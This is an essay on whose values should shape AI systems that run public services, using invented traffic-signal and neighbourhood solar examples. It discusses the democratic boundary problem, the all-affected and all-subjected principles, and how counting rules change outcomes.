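# Whose Values Count When AI Runs Public Infrastructure

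## What values a public AI system needs and why they are contested

A public AI system is one that a public body uses to run, or make some of the decisions in, a service that people depend on and can rarely avoid. Cities use these systems to time traffic signals and plan school hours, public utilities to distribute electricity, and welfare offices to choose which claims to check. Each of these jobs involves balancing some people's interests against others'. A longer green light on one street means a longer wait on the street that crosses it, and an official who is checking one household's claim can't check another's at the same time. Someone has to decide how to balance these interests, and with an AI system much of that happens early, through choices about data and formulas that look like engineering.

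Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals and values it is supposed to serve, but this definition doesn't specify whose goals those are. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that this question has no general answer, and that a system is aligned to some degree, for some people, with some tradeoffs. LaCroix borrows a model from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, gives a task to an agent who may not do what the principal wants. When the agent is an AI system, this can go wrong in three separate ways. The system's formal objective may be a poor proxy for the real goal. The people in charge may be unable to see or check what the system does. And the people it should serve may want incompatible things. Better engineering can help with the first two problems, but it cannot remove a conflict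 among the people the system should serve, since a system may meet its objective exactly, in full view, and still benefit one group while harming another.

Nearly everyone shares some values, but these are too broad to specify what a public AI system should do. John P. Nelson's *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, in which over 90% supported physical safety and equal access to civil rights, and over 80% supported privacy and the protection of minority interests. But Nelson also observes that people who all favour fairness disagree about what is fair in a given case. LaCroix explains that the more people a designer has to include, the less their specific values overlap, until only ideas as broad as justice or welfare remain, and those are too coarse to serve as an objective. A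 signal controller, for example, needs a number of seconds for each phase, and near-universal support for safety does not determine that number. Nelson is more hopeful and thinks citizens who deliberate together can also agree on particular uses of technology, but somebody still has to set the signal timings while they deliberate.

### How infrastructure differs from a consumer product

Someone who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another without affecting other users, but everyone waiting at a crossing shares the same signal phase. A city can reduce conflict between their needs by setting different goals in different places, as Mirjalili (2026) suggests in *AI-powered traffic lights trialled*. For example, it could give pedestrians more time in a shopping area and buses priority on a busy bus route, but the needs of people at the same crossing would still conflict.

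Public AI systems are also hard to leave. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI and public space in Montréal, points out that residents often cannot opt out of public services that rely on AI, and that the burden of leaving falls unequally. In theory a household can escape a town's signals by moving away, but this is hardest for people with little money or poor health. A firm can see that customers are unhappy when they leave, but a public body largely lacks this check because many people have to stay. Mushkani adds that a city may also find a vendor's proprietary system hard to audit or replace once municipal routines depend on it. A badly chosen value can then remain in use after the officials who chose it have left.

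*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many rules of human rights law, criminal procedure and administrative law exist to protect people against a powerful state, and that when public bodies use AI, they still have the extra duties these rules create. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats officials as agents of the public who work within mandates set by law. But it also argues that anti-discrimination and consumer-protection law make private firms agents of the public for certain purposes. The difference between public infrastructure and a private product is therefore one of degree, with a traffic signal close to the infrastructure end.

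### A town's traffic signals

The following example is invented, and later sections use it too. An AI controls a town's traffic signals, and 1,000 people use the crossings. The town can run the AI on a Fast or a Slow setting, and its choice applies to all of them. Compared with Slow, Fast saves 900 drivers 1 minute a day each and delays 100 slow walkers by 12 minutes a day each.

In July 2026, Mirjalili wrote about a plan by the City of Moreton Bay, north of Brisbane, to trial AI-run traffic signals at one suburban intersection later that year. Mirjalili cites a Pittsburgh pilot that cut travel time by 25% and waiting by 40%. These figures do not show who gained the time, and Mirjalili considers the hard part to be "deciding whose time matters most".

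### Where values enter

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) examines each stage of building a machine-learning system and looks for places where stakeholders could have a say. It defines stakeholders as everyone the system affects, whether or not they use it, own it or can vote on it.

The first question is whether to build the system at all, since the best solution to a problem may involve no new technology. Stakeholders can also set conditions for accepting a system. For example, some might accept software that filters job applications only if tests show that its bias is low enough. Bachmann and colleagues want each use to be authorised separately, because organisations often use systems for purposes other than the ones they were built for.

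The data a system uses can also be skewed. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can go there. The software learns from arrest records, which track police activity more closely than they track crime. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, the forecasts send more police to those districts, and the next round of data confirms the pattern. Signal control has less obvious versions of the problem. *DeCoR* (2026), a method for designing streets and their signals together, takes its vehicle numbers from video and its pedestrian numbers from Wi-Fi logs, which miss pedestrians who carry no connected device.

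Many systems also need to learn from labels, the answers that people attach to examples, and the people who do the labelling often disagree. A developer can treat the majority answer as the truth or keep the whole spread of answers. Bachmann and colleagues favour treating some of this disagreement as legitimate instead of as error. The way judgments are counted can greatly change the result. In a workshop that Mushkani ran in Montréal, residents compared pictures of public spaces from two image generators, one of them tuned to local preferences. The tuned generator won 700 comparisons, the other won 300, and 1,100 favoured neither. Support for the tuned generator is therefore 70% if the neutral judgments are excluded and a third if they are included.

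The choice of model architecture is not only a matter for specialists, because it affects how well anyone can explain the system's outputs and how much energy the system uses. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) offers a usable test: technical detail matters wherever two technically different systems affect a public value, such as equity or accountability, differently.

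Values are easiest to see in the objective, the formula that the software works to maximise or minimise. Whole groups of people can be missing from it. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 papers on coordinating signals by deep reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score. Only 2 of the 44 included pedestrians or other travellers outside private vehicles in the score. The rest used quantities such as vehicle queues and waiting times, so a controller could in principle keep a pedestrian waiting for hours without lowering its score. Zhang and colleagues' own score counts every delayed traveller equally, whether on foot, in a car or on public transport. *DeCoR* scores pedestrians and vehicles separately, with adjustable coefficients, and adds steep penalties for extreme delays. These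 two formulas can rank the same pair of signal plans in opposite orders, and a city cannot determine from traffic counts which formula to prefer.

In *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?*, Levinson (2026) estimates that at 168 intersections in Sydney, pedestrians wait an average of 39.8 seconds per crossing if they all obey the signal, while vehicles wait an average of 10.4 seconds. Levinson also calculates that if the signals at 95 sites had a target of serving waiting pedestrians within 30 seconds, pedestrians would save 440 hours and vehicles would lose 886. With an average of 1.2 people per vehicle, that loss is about 1,063 person-hours, so the change is a net benefit only if an hour of a pedestrian's waiting counts more than 2.42 times as much as an hour of a vehicle occupant's. This ratio is a weight, meaning how much one person's view or interest counts relative to another's. The break-even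 weight can be calculated, but whether pedestrians deserve a higher one is a question about values. At 29 of the 95 sites, however, the change would save time for both groups. Part of aligning a signal system is finding such improvements, which a city can make without settling whose time matters more.

Some systems, especially language models, then go through fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a trained model to fit human preferences. Bachmann and colleagues object that current methods tend to ignore whether the people consulted are representative. Running a system involves further choices about which live information it uses and how it handles conflicts between principles. The public can't vote on every signal change, so its input has to come as general principles agreed in advance.

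A public AI system should meet some standard before it goes into service. Bachmann and colleagues would have stakeholders set that standard at the start, though they note that people may still dispute whether the finished system has met it. Systems that score or sort people also need a threshold at which the authority acts. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of handing out a scarce public resource. Strict ranking serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, whereas weighted prioritisation gives each category a fixed share. Suppose there are 50 housing places and two categories of 50 people. Strict ranking gives all 50 places to the top category, while equal weights, with the same data and budget, give all 100 people the same 50% chance. Moon and Guha also show that under strict ranking the ratio between different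 groups' chances can grow without limit as the resource gets scarcer, so a rule that seemed tolerable in a good year may seem very different after a budget cut.

Bachmann and colleagues do not cover appeals, and they set monitoring and audits aside as questions of wider governance. Leaving out appeals is a serious gap for a service that people cannot leave, because an appeal may be their only way to challenge it. Mushkani's scheme for cities would fill part of this gap by having a city take and track complaints, offer independent review, and write contracts that let it pause or end a system's use. The rules for appeal also involve value judgments about who may complain, about what, and whether a successful complaint changes one decision or the setting behind it.

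### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single view for designers to find and build into an AI system. If designers settle value-laden questions by asking society what it wants, the answer depends on three choices of their own, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

People have standing if their values count when designers set the system's values. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns from its occupants how fast to drive. The occupants benefit from speed, but the pollution mostly affects people outside the car, who have no standing. Baum cites a finding that programming alone can change a self-driving car's energy efficiency by 13% per mile, which is a large amount across all the world's cars. The invented town would make the same mistake if it sent its questionnaire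 only to licensed drivers.

Designers use measurement to find out the values of people with standing, and different methods can give very different results. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car would learn to speed from her driving but to save energy from her stated opinions, and either could reflect her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. Baum attributes much of that spread to differences in procedure. In the town, a count of people at the crossings would miss any slow walker who had given up on the trip.

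An aggregation rule, such as majority vote, is a way to combine many individual views into one decision. Designers who don't choose a rule still end up using one. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a vocal minority of users taught it obscenities. A town that adjusted its traffic signals after every complaint would be using much the same rule, giving the most weight to the people who complained most.

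Baum says designers cannot leave these three choices to the AI. A process for consulting people can address whom to consult, but how it does so depends on how somebody first set it up. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. An AI instructed to find out who should have standing would likewise have to start by consulting someone, by some method, and combining the answers under some rule.

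The argument is sound for the first set-up, but that first choice can be provisional, as the widening of the franchise shows. The argument also doesn't show that engineers should make the choice, since an elected council could do it. Bachmann and colleagues propose that a deliberative council with expert advisers might decide how much weight each group gets, but then somebody has to decide who sits on that council. The same question arises about whoever makes that decision, and so on until it reaches an institution whose authority people already accept.

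Baum considers several reasons for asking the public which values an AI system should follow. Designers who would rather not think about ethics may want to pass the job to society, but they would still have to make the three choices themselves. The procedural reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The wise-crowd reason is that many people together tend to reach better results than one person alone. Baum notices a tension between the procedural and wise-crowd reasons. Calling a result "better" requires a standard, and using the crowd's own view as that standard would be circular. Anyone who relies on the wise-crowd reason has therefore already settled on some values independently of the crowd, which is what the procedural reason was meant to prevent.

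The two reasons would lead the town's council to act differently. Under the procedural reason, the council asks the slow walkers because they bear the waiting, even if their answers contain nothing new. If it asks them for the wise-crowd reason, that is because they know things about the crossings that the detectors miss, and it could stop asking once it had better detectors. The wise-crowd reason would also favour overruling a consultation result that looked worse by the council's own standard, while the procedural reason would favour accepting it.

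Baum concludes that the procedural reason is weakened, though not defeated, because designers can reduce their influence on the outcome but cannot remove it. Baum also concludes that designers might do as well to adopt a fixed ethical view, such as maximising welfare, and defend it openly. This is less convincing for a public body than for a private developer. Officials hold their authority on the public's behalf, so they owe residents a say whether or not consulting them improves signal timing.

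## Who has a claim to be counted

Before officials can give residents a say, they have to know who counts as a resident, and they cannot settle this by a vote. Every vote needs a list of voters drawn up beforehand, and counting the ballots correctly does not help if they went to the wrong people. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan, who gave it that name in 1983, argued that it leads to an endless regress. If the people affected by a decision should make it, someone must first decide who those people are. That earlier decision also affects people, so by the same rule they should make it together, which requires another list. Whelan concluded that the problem cannot be solved within democratic theory.

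Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that nobody has to vote on whom a decision affects, because people can work it out from a theory of interests and evidence about what the decision would do. Arrhenius compares this with how utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, define well-being. They don't ask which definition would produce the most of it. They argue about which definition is correct, and democrats can argue about the right electorate in the same way. Arrhenius also thought at first that the regress would stop by itself once everybody had a vote. *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* drops this claim, because nothing guarantees that each round would bring in more people than the last.

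The reply removes the logical puzzle, but a practical problem remains because people disagree about the right electorate and a public body has to act on somebody's answer. Still, if some answers are better than others, a council can be wrong about whom it consulted, and someone it left out can show this with evidence. The relevant evidence depends on the council's test, which might be who belongs to the community, who has to obey the decision, or who has something to gain or lose from it.

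### A neighbourhood's solar power

In a renewable energy community, households produce power locally, often with solar panels, and share or trade it. Solar output changes with the weather, so some communities use AI to forecast supply and demand, set prices that encourage people to run washing machines on sunny afternoons, and schedule when electric cars charge. How the AI shares out the power can also change the bills of households without panels.

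Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 households share a local network and 80 of them have solar panels. The AI currently spreads surplus power evenly across all 200. The panel owners propose an owner-first rule, which would cut each owner's bill by €12 a month and add €8 a month to every other household's bill. The 80 owners would gain €960 a month in total, and the other 120 households would lose the same amount.

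If each household has one vote and chooses the rule that gives it the lower bill, the even split wins by 120 to 80. If only members of the energy community can vote, and only 40 of the households without panels have formally joined, owner-first wins by 80 to 40. If only households with at least one citizen can vote, and 50 of the households without panels have none while every household with panels has one, owner-first wins by 80 to 70. The bills and opinions are the same in all three votes, so the result changes only because different households can vote.

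### Citizenship and residence

The most familiar test is membership. On this view, the people who live in a public authority's territory should make its decisions together, without outsiders, because they share its services and have to live with one another's choices. The test is also practical, since people can know who counts before they start to argue about a decision.

The main objection is that a border may have little to do with whom a decision helps or harms. Arrhenius imagines that the United States plans a nuclear test and holds a referendum on the site. Fallout from one site would harm only Americans, and fallout from the other, near the border, would harm only Mexicans. American voters choose the site near the border. If membership were all that mattered, nobody could object that the wrong people had voted. Arrhenius also gives a real example, Barsebäck, a former nuclear plant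 on the Swedish coast. All of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of it, but Sweden's parliament controlled the choice of site and the Danes had almost no say.

Defenders of membership can reply that the people who live in a place are usually the ones its decisions affect. Goodin examines this reply in an essay in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), a collection of working papers. Neighbours once dealt with each other far more often, and in more ways, than with strangers, so an electorate defined by territory roughly matched the people its decisions affected. Goodin thinks globalisation has ended this match. That seems more convincing for trade or climate policy than for a pedestrian crossing, which still mostly affects people near it.

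Arrhenius's distinction between an ideal and a decision method makes it possible to keep the map while allowing exceptions to it. An ideal describes what would make a decision fully democratic, while a decision method is a rule that a real institution can follow. A list of residents may be a good method even though postcodes are not part of any democratic ideal, and a council can depart from the list where it clearly gives the wrong answer. In the solar case, residence works fairly well, but citizenship works badly because a household without citizens would pay the same extra €8 as its neighbours without being counted.

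### Having to obey the decision

The all-subjected principle holds that people who must obey a decision should have a part in making it. The argument is that governments can force people to comply with their rules, and nobody should have to obey rules they had no chance to shape. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, connects this principle with the historical extension of the vote. During the French Revolution, the feminist Olympe de Gouges argued that if women had the right to go to the scaffold, they should have the right to enter the legislature.

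Critics object that the principle can be too narrow. Swedish law on nuclear plants did not bind the people of Copenhagen, who might have suffered most from an accident. The principle can also be too wide. Arrhenius points out that Sweden's seat-belt law binds people who never travel by car, because they would face prosecution if they rode without a belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on Earth, since anyone who went there and broke it would face prosecution. As a repair, the political theorist Ludvig Beckman proposes counting only people who have legal duties and face institutions that can enforce those duties.

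The repair would keep most of the world out of South African elections, but it is hard to apply to AI. A red light is a legal command, so everyone at a crossing is subject to whatever controls the signals. The solar software issues no legal commands, but it raises some households' bills, and they have to pay because they need electricity. Those households have a claim under this test only if a charge they can't avoid counts as subjection, but in that case the test is close to counting everyone the decision affects. Arrhenius suggests treating legal subjection as one of several ways a decision can affect a person, which fits the solar case better than choosing one principle over the other.

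### Having something at stake

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes how the idea moved into democratic theory from a maxim of Roman origin that what touches all needs the approval of all. The premise is that people should have some control over the forces that shape their lives, including other people's decisions. Someone with no say in those decisions is at the mercy of whoever makes them. Fung and Gray contrast the principle with the common assumption that democracy starts from a fixed set of citizens in a fixed territory.

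Almost everything affects somebody slightly, so the principle needs limits. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether any interest is enough or only especially significant ones, and whether the effect must be actual, probable or merely possible. Some effects seem to give no claim to a say, such as a resident's misery because the neighbours read books the resident finds disgusting. Philosophers call the wish to stop them a "nosy preference". *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* ties inclusion more narrowly to people's essential interests in developing themselves and directing their own lives. An extra €8 a month could threaten those interests in a household that already struggles to heat its home, but make no real difference next door. A council that adopted this narrower version would have to look into people's finances before deciding who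 had a vote.

In a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Robert Nozick, four men propose marriage to one woman. Her choice greatly affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius answers that having a say can mean having a veto or a right to speak or make proposals, not only a vote. The suitors may plead their case, but the woman decides, because her interest in her own marriage is so basic. Likewise, an energy community could give everyone a vote on the sharing rule while letting each household alone decide whether the software may turn down its heating.

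The political theorist David Miller raised a different problem, that the principle is circular. Suppose "affected" means ending up better or worse off than now. In the solar case, the households without panels would be affected if owner-first won, but not if the even split stayed. The council would need to know the result before it could decide who should vote. Arrhenius replies that we should look at a person's stakes, meaning how much better or worse off that person would be under one option than under another, rather than compare the result with the present. The households without panels have €8 a month at stake whichever rule wins.

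Another worry is that the principle leads to a regress. If one household has the deciding vote, its vote affects everyone else, so perhaps they should vote on how it votes. Arrhenius shows that this would only repeat the original decision. Suppose two of three people would gain one unit each under option A, and the third would gain one unit under option B. With one vote each, A wins. A second ballot on how the deciding voter should vote would again lead to either A or B, with the same gains for the same people, so they would have the same claims to influence as before.

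### Does everyone in the world have a claim?

*Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) gives the most radical version of the all-affected principle. As Lagerspetz reconstructs the argument, it begins with the same circularity. The decision itself determines whose situation changes, so the electorate has to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. The options are not fixed either, because a euro or an hour that a council spends on one project could have gone to a different project, for different people. Everyone therefore has a possible interest in every decision. Goodin accepts that almost everyone on Earth should ideally be able to vote on almost any decision, wherever it is made, but grants that this may be wildly impractical. In that case, we should look for the feasible arrangements that come closest to it.

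Arrhenius rejects the step from actual stakes to possible ones. A person has a claim if they have something at stake in the choice between the options under consideration. Whether some other choice might have affected them is irrelevant. If the effects are uncertain, a person can have less influence the less likely the decision is to affect them. Most people in the world would then have almost no influence on most decisions.

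This is a good answer once there is a list of options, but somebody has to write the list. Suppose the energy community's managers offer only two plans, both owner-first, which divide the savings differently among the 80 panel owners. The other 120 households would pay €8 more under either plan, so they have no stake in the choice and, by Arrhenius's test, no claim to vote on it. The managers have left out the option that would have spared them the increase. Goodin was therefore right that the choice of options matters, even if it doesn't follow that the whole world should vote. A more modest remedy is to let more people propose options than vote on the final choice. Anyone on the network could suggest a sharing rule, and the council would work out who has a stake only after seeing the suggestions.

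Goodin also argues that including too many people does no harm. People with nothing at stake would vote at random, their votes would cancel out, and the people with real stakes would decide. Lagerspetz tests this with 1,000 people whom a decision affects and a million whom it doesn't. Even if the million do vote at random, the argument fails at these numbers. A million random votes rarely split evenly, and the standard deviation of the gap between the two sides is 1,000 votes, the square root of a million. The 1,000 affected people would therefore lose about 16% of the time even if they all agreed. If they divided 600 to 400, the random votes would overturn their majority about 42% of the time.

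Lagerspetz's own objection is that real people with little at stake don't toss coins to decide their votes. They often vote out of prejudice, mistaken ideas about their interests, or nosy preferences, and then the smaller group can govern itself only when the larger one happens to let it. This is also a problem for the advice to come as close as possible to a worldwide vote, because a larger electorate is not always closer to the ideal. A national vote on one neighbourhood's solar power would include more of the world than a local vote, but it would let millions of strangers outvote the 200 households.

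### What the tests imply for the solar case

The table applies the tests to people connected with the solar scheme. The column for the all-affected principle uses Arrhenius's version, which compares the options under consideration.

| Person | Resident citizens | Residents | All-subjected | All-affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen who lives there and has panels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-citizen who lives there without panels | No | Yes | Only if unavoidable charges count | Yes |
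| Landlord who lives elsewhere and owns panels on the roof | No | No | If the scheme's rules bind the landlord | Yes |
| Household in the next district | No | No | Only if the rule imposes charges there | If its bills or supply would change |
| Technician who commutes to work on the network | No | No | If the software directs the work | If the choice of rule would change the work |
| Someone who will move in next year | No | Not yet | Not yet | If the rule will still be in force |

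None of the columns looks right for every row. In *Who Should Decide*, Valentini argues that the search for one general democratic principle is misguided. She thinks the usual candidates often identify features that matter to how a decision should be made, but don't settle who is entitled to make it. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller argues that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle is satisfactory, and that the electorate has to be chosen to fit both the domain (where and to whom the decisions apply) and the scope (which issues are on the agenda).

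Miller's point is useful for AI systems because their scope tends to change. If the solar software only divides surplus power among 200 connected households, those households are a reasonable electorate. If the operator later uses it to set charges for the whole district, that electorate is too small, even though the software may look the same. The sensible approach for local infrastructure is to start with residents, whatever their citizenship, and then add others who can show they have a stake. The council would repeat this whenever the system gained a new function. Whether people with larger stakes should have larger weights is a separate question.

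Who should be included also depends on why people are being consulted. The all-affected principle fits Baum's procedural reason, but Arrhenius notes that it fits poorly with the wise-crowd idea that democracy is valuable because it produces better answers. That idea favors including people who are more likely than chance to be right. An engineer from another country might then have a better claim to vote on the sharing rule than a tenant who pays the bill, and a council could exclude a tenant who tended to get such questions wrong. For a service that people can't leave, this is a strong reason to ask experts for advice but base the right to vote on having a stake.

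### Commuters, non-citizens and workers

When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote. Many argued that suburban residents who commuted to the centre should have had a vote too, since they would also pay. Under the all-affected principle, the commuters had a good case. But city residents also breathed the air and lived with the noise all day, and commuters might have outvoted them on the state of their own streets.

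One solution is to give the decision to a body whose members more closely match the people it affects, such as a regional transport authority. Arrhenius sees a rough version of this idea in the European Union's principle of subsidiarity, which holds that authorities should take decisions as close to the citizen as possible. Where no such body exists, a town can still give its neighbours a say without giving them a vote. The invented town with the Fast and Slow signal settings could let the next town's council propose timings and require its own officials to reply in public. But if most of the drivers lived elsewhere, a right to comment would be a poor substitute for a share in the decision.

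Non-citizens who live in the town present an easier case. They wait at the same crossings as citizens and obey the same signals, so both the all-subjected and all-affected principles include them. The objection that voting belongs to citizens is strongest for national elections, which settle a country's laws and foreign relations. A claim to help set signal timings doesn't imply a claim to vote on those matters. In practice, the danger is that a town excludes non-citizens by accident, for example by drawing a consultation sample from a register of voters, which leaves out everyone who isn't entitled to register.

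A public AI system also depends on people who may never use it. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, call them secondary stakeholders because they influence AI systems and are affected by them, but only have an indirect relationship with them. The researchers interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about their part in AI. They argue that to participate meaningfully, people first need enough information to make a decision, then a real chance to refuse, and then some power to shape the outcome. They also argue that broad terms-of-service agreements do not provide real consent, and that data contributors often never consented at all.

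The solar software might learn from the meter readings of thousands of households in other towns, and it might determine a technician's shifts. The technician has a claim to influence how the software assigns work, and the distant households have a claim to influence how the operator uses their data. Neither claim covers how 200 other households divide their savings. Treating all of these people as "stakeholders in the system", with equal influence over every decision, would give them too much say over other people's bills and probably too little over their own work and data.

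### People who cannot take part

A person's interests can count in a decision even if that person has no vote. Officials count someone's interests when they consider how a decision would affect that person, for example by including a child's waiting time in the score that a signal controller is designed to improve. Voting lets people press their own interests. Many adults can vote but go uncounted, since most of the signal controllers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed left pedestrians out of the score. Young children, people not yet born and animals cannot vote, so the most anyone can do is count their interests.

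Lagerspetz argues that a representative makes someone a participant only if that person can authorise the representative. The unborn cannot authorise anyone, so appointing a representative for them does not give them a right to participate. Appointing one may lead to morally better decisions, and officials should judge the practice by whether it does.

Children are the most borderline case. Voting rules use age as a rough measure of political competence, and Arrhenius asks which age is right and whether it should be the same for every kind of decision. A twelve-year-old who knows little about taxation may know a great deal about the crossing outside the school. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and that their values can differ from those of their elders, so leaving them out can change the result. Baum adds that the loss may be small as long as parents have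 standing, because parents care about their children's success. But parents' votes can still miss children's interests, as the signals example shows. A parent who drives to work gains a minute a day from the Fast setting, while a small child who walks slowly may lose 12. If the parent votes with the drive in mind, or hasn't noticed the child's wait, the count records the household as favouring Fast. Officials could easily ask schoolchildren about their crossings, and could count their waiting time even without asking.

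Baum is concerned that present generations tend to value future ones less than themselves. An AI that learned its values only from people alive today would probably copy this bias. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model* that the all-affected principle does not require including future people, because we cannot affect people who live several generations after us. A well-known argument for claims of this kind is that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. Someone who would not have existed under a different policy is arguably no worse off because of the policy that was chosen.

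Even if Tännsjö is right, the argument has little bearing on most infrastructure. A signal controller or a solar-sharing rule may last for 10 or 20 years, and most of the adults who will move into the neighbourhood in that time are already alive somewhere else. They will exist whichever option a council chooses, and the choice will affect them. Nobody knows who they are, but the council can still estimate how many newcomers will probably rent homes without panels and include their bills in its forecast. It can also set a date for reviewing the rule, when those who have arrived can vote on it themselves.

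For the distant future, Arrhenius suggests in Bowman's collection that "guardian angels" could vote in the interests of people who do not yet exist. With such voters, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being. A rule about who votes can therefore bring in a moral theory that nobody voted for. This theory can favour a huge population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller and much happier one, a consequence that many people reject.

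Baum argues that animals should count because they can suffer. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and if they learned their values only from farm managers, they could treat the animals worse than human farmhands, who may feel some empathy. If they also took account of what the animals wanted, they might find ways to reduce the suffering, or even conclude that they should set the animals free. However, it is hard to find out what a cow wants, because even if researchers watch its behaviour or scan its brain, a human has to interpret the results. Giving an equal vote to every organism with standing could also let the most numerous species decide everything. A public body that wants to protect animals would do better to limit the harm its systems may cause them than to try to give them votes.

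### People with abhorrent views

Baum also asks whether an AI should learn from people such as serial killers, who might train a self-driving car to drive in especially dangerous ways. Some democracies take the vote away from people with criminal convictions, and designers might want a similar exclusion. But deciding whom to exclude is difficult, because ideas about madness and mental illness have changed greatly over the centuries and the current ones may also be wrong.

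A council can refuse to count some of a resident's preferences while still counting the resident. Someone with violent racist views still needs to cross the road and heat a home, and has the same claim as anyone else to have those interests counted. But the council can ignore that person's wish that a neighbour of another race should wait longer at the lights. The wish is an extreme nosy preference, and the reasons for ignoring a resident's disgust at someone else's books apply to it even more strongly.

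This won't catch every case, because people can hide a hateful motive behind an ordinary preference, such as a vote against a new crossing near a mosque. If many residents have such motives, no plausible test of standing will remove them all, and the minority needs protections that don't depend on how the majority votes. But excluding people for their opinions is more dangerous, because it gives whoever runs the count a reason to call opponents abhorrent.

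### Indigenous peoples and consent

The tests so far assume that a government may decide who is counted. Many Indigenous peoples dispute this, which is one reason they often reject the word "stakeholder". The word became prominent in writing about corporate strategy, and Ajmani and colleagues trace it to a 1984 book by R. Edward Freeman. They distinguish a wide sense, which includes anyone who can affect or be affected by what an organisation sets out to do, from a narrow sense, which includes only those whose support it needs to exist. In both senses, people matter because of their relationship to the organisation.

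An Indigenous people that governed a river valley before the state existed regards itself as a political community with its own laws and authority over the land, whose agreement a government needs. On a list of stakeholders, it appears as one interest among many, beside the power company, the fishing club and the chamber of commerce. Some Indigenous people also dislike the word "stakeholder" because settlers used wooden stakes to claim Indigenous land. For these reasons, many prefer to be called rights holders.

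The right in question is usually free, prior and informed consent. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted by the General Assembly in 2007, asks states to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions to obtain this consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. It has a similar provision for projects that affect their lands and resources. "Free" means without pressure, and "prior" means before the decision, when refusal can still change it. If a regional energy authority wanted its AI to manage a dam on Indigenous land, a survey of everyone on the grid might show 95% in favour, and the Indigenous community might be most of the other 5%. As stakeholders in an ordinary consultation, its members would have lost, but under a right of consent the authority would still need their agreement.

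Governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about how far the right of consent goes. The Declaration is not a treaty, and some governments read it as a duty to seek agreement in good faith, which leaves the final decision with the state. Many Indigenous advocates reply that consent means little if the other side can go ahead without it. Another objection is that a special right of consent conflicts with the equality of citizens. But the claim rests on a people's prior authority over its land, not on its members mattering more as individuals. Sweden would not have treated Denmark as one more stakeholder in Barsebäck, and nobody would have called it unequal to ask for the Danish government's agreement. This argument is strong for a dam on Indigenous land, and weaker for a citywide signal system that treats Indigenous residents the same as their neighbours.

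Past violence also affects any count based on the present population. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, observes that Indigenous peoples were once the only inhabitants of the Americas and are now a small minority there. Disease explains part of the decline and makes the exact effect of genocide hard to calculate, but without the genocide there would clearly be many more Indigenous people today. An AI that gives equal weight to everyone now alive therefore gives less weight to Indigenous values than it would have without the killing. Baum says that using such a system without some allowance for this history amounts to accepting that "might makes right".

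### Controlling who is counted

Killing is the most extreme way to change who is counted, and Baum lists many milder ones. When designers write the rules, for example, they can give standing only to people who are likely to agree with them, or pick whichever of several defensible rules produces the result they want. The second method is hard to detect because the rule itself may be respectable. In the solar example, the panel owners could say that only members of the energy community should vote on its rules. Many clubs work that way, and under this rule the owners would win by 80 to 40.

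Others leave the rules alone and change who manages to take part. Baum's examples from elections include violence against Black voters in the United States, campaigns that tell opponents the wrong date, and employers who refuse to give workers time off to vote. An energy community could similarly exclude people by holding its vote only through an app in one language. If AI systems ever had standing themselves, someone could use a new method and outvote the human population by copying the software.

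A council can make this kind of manipulation harder by publishing its test of standing and its reasons before it surveys opinion or writes the options. It can also recount the result under other reasonable tests. If the even split won among residents, among citizens and among scheme members, the choice of list would matter little. In the solar example the result changes with the list, so the council has to defend its list openly and cannot present the result simply as what the neighbourhood wants.

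Some attempts to change who counts are acceptable. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that shifts society's combined values in a direction the actor prefers. The campaign for women's suffrage fits this definition, and Baum suggests it was a good manipulation because it led to a better rule about who has standing. Judging that rule better requires a standard that does not come from the vote itself, since an all-male electorate was in no position to settle the matter by its own majority.

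## Whether those with more at stake should count for more

Most public votes give each eligible person one vote. In the town choosing between the Fast and Slow signal settings, Fast would win by 900 to 100 if everyone voted for the setting that saves them time. But under Fast, each driver gains only a minute a day while each slow walker loses 12, and a ballot that records only which setting people prefer doesn't show this difference.

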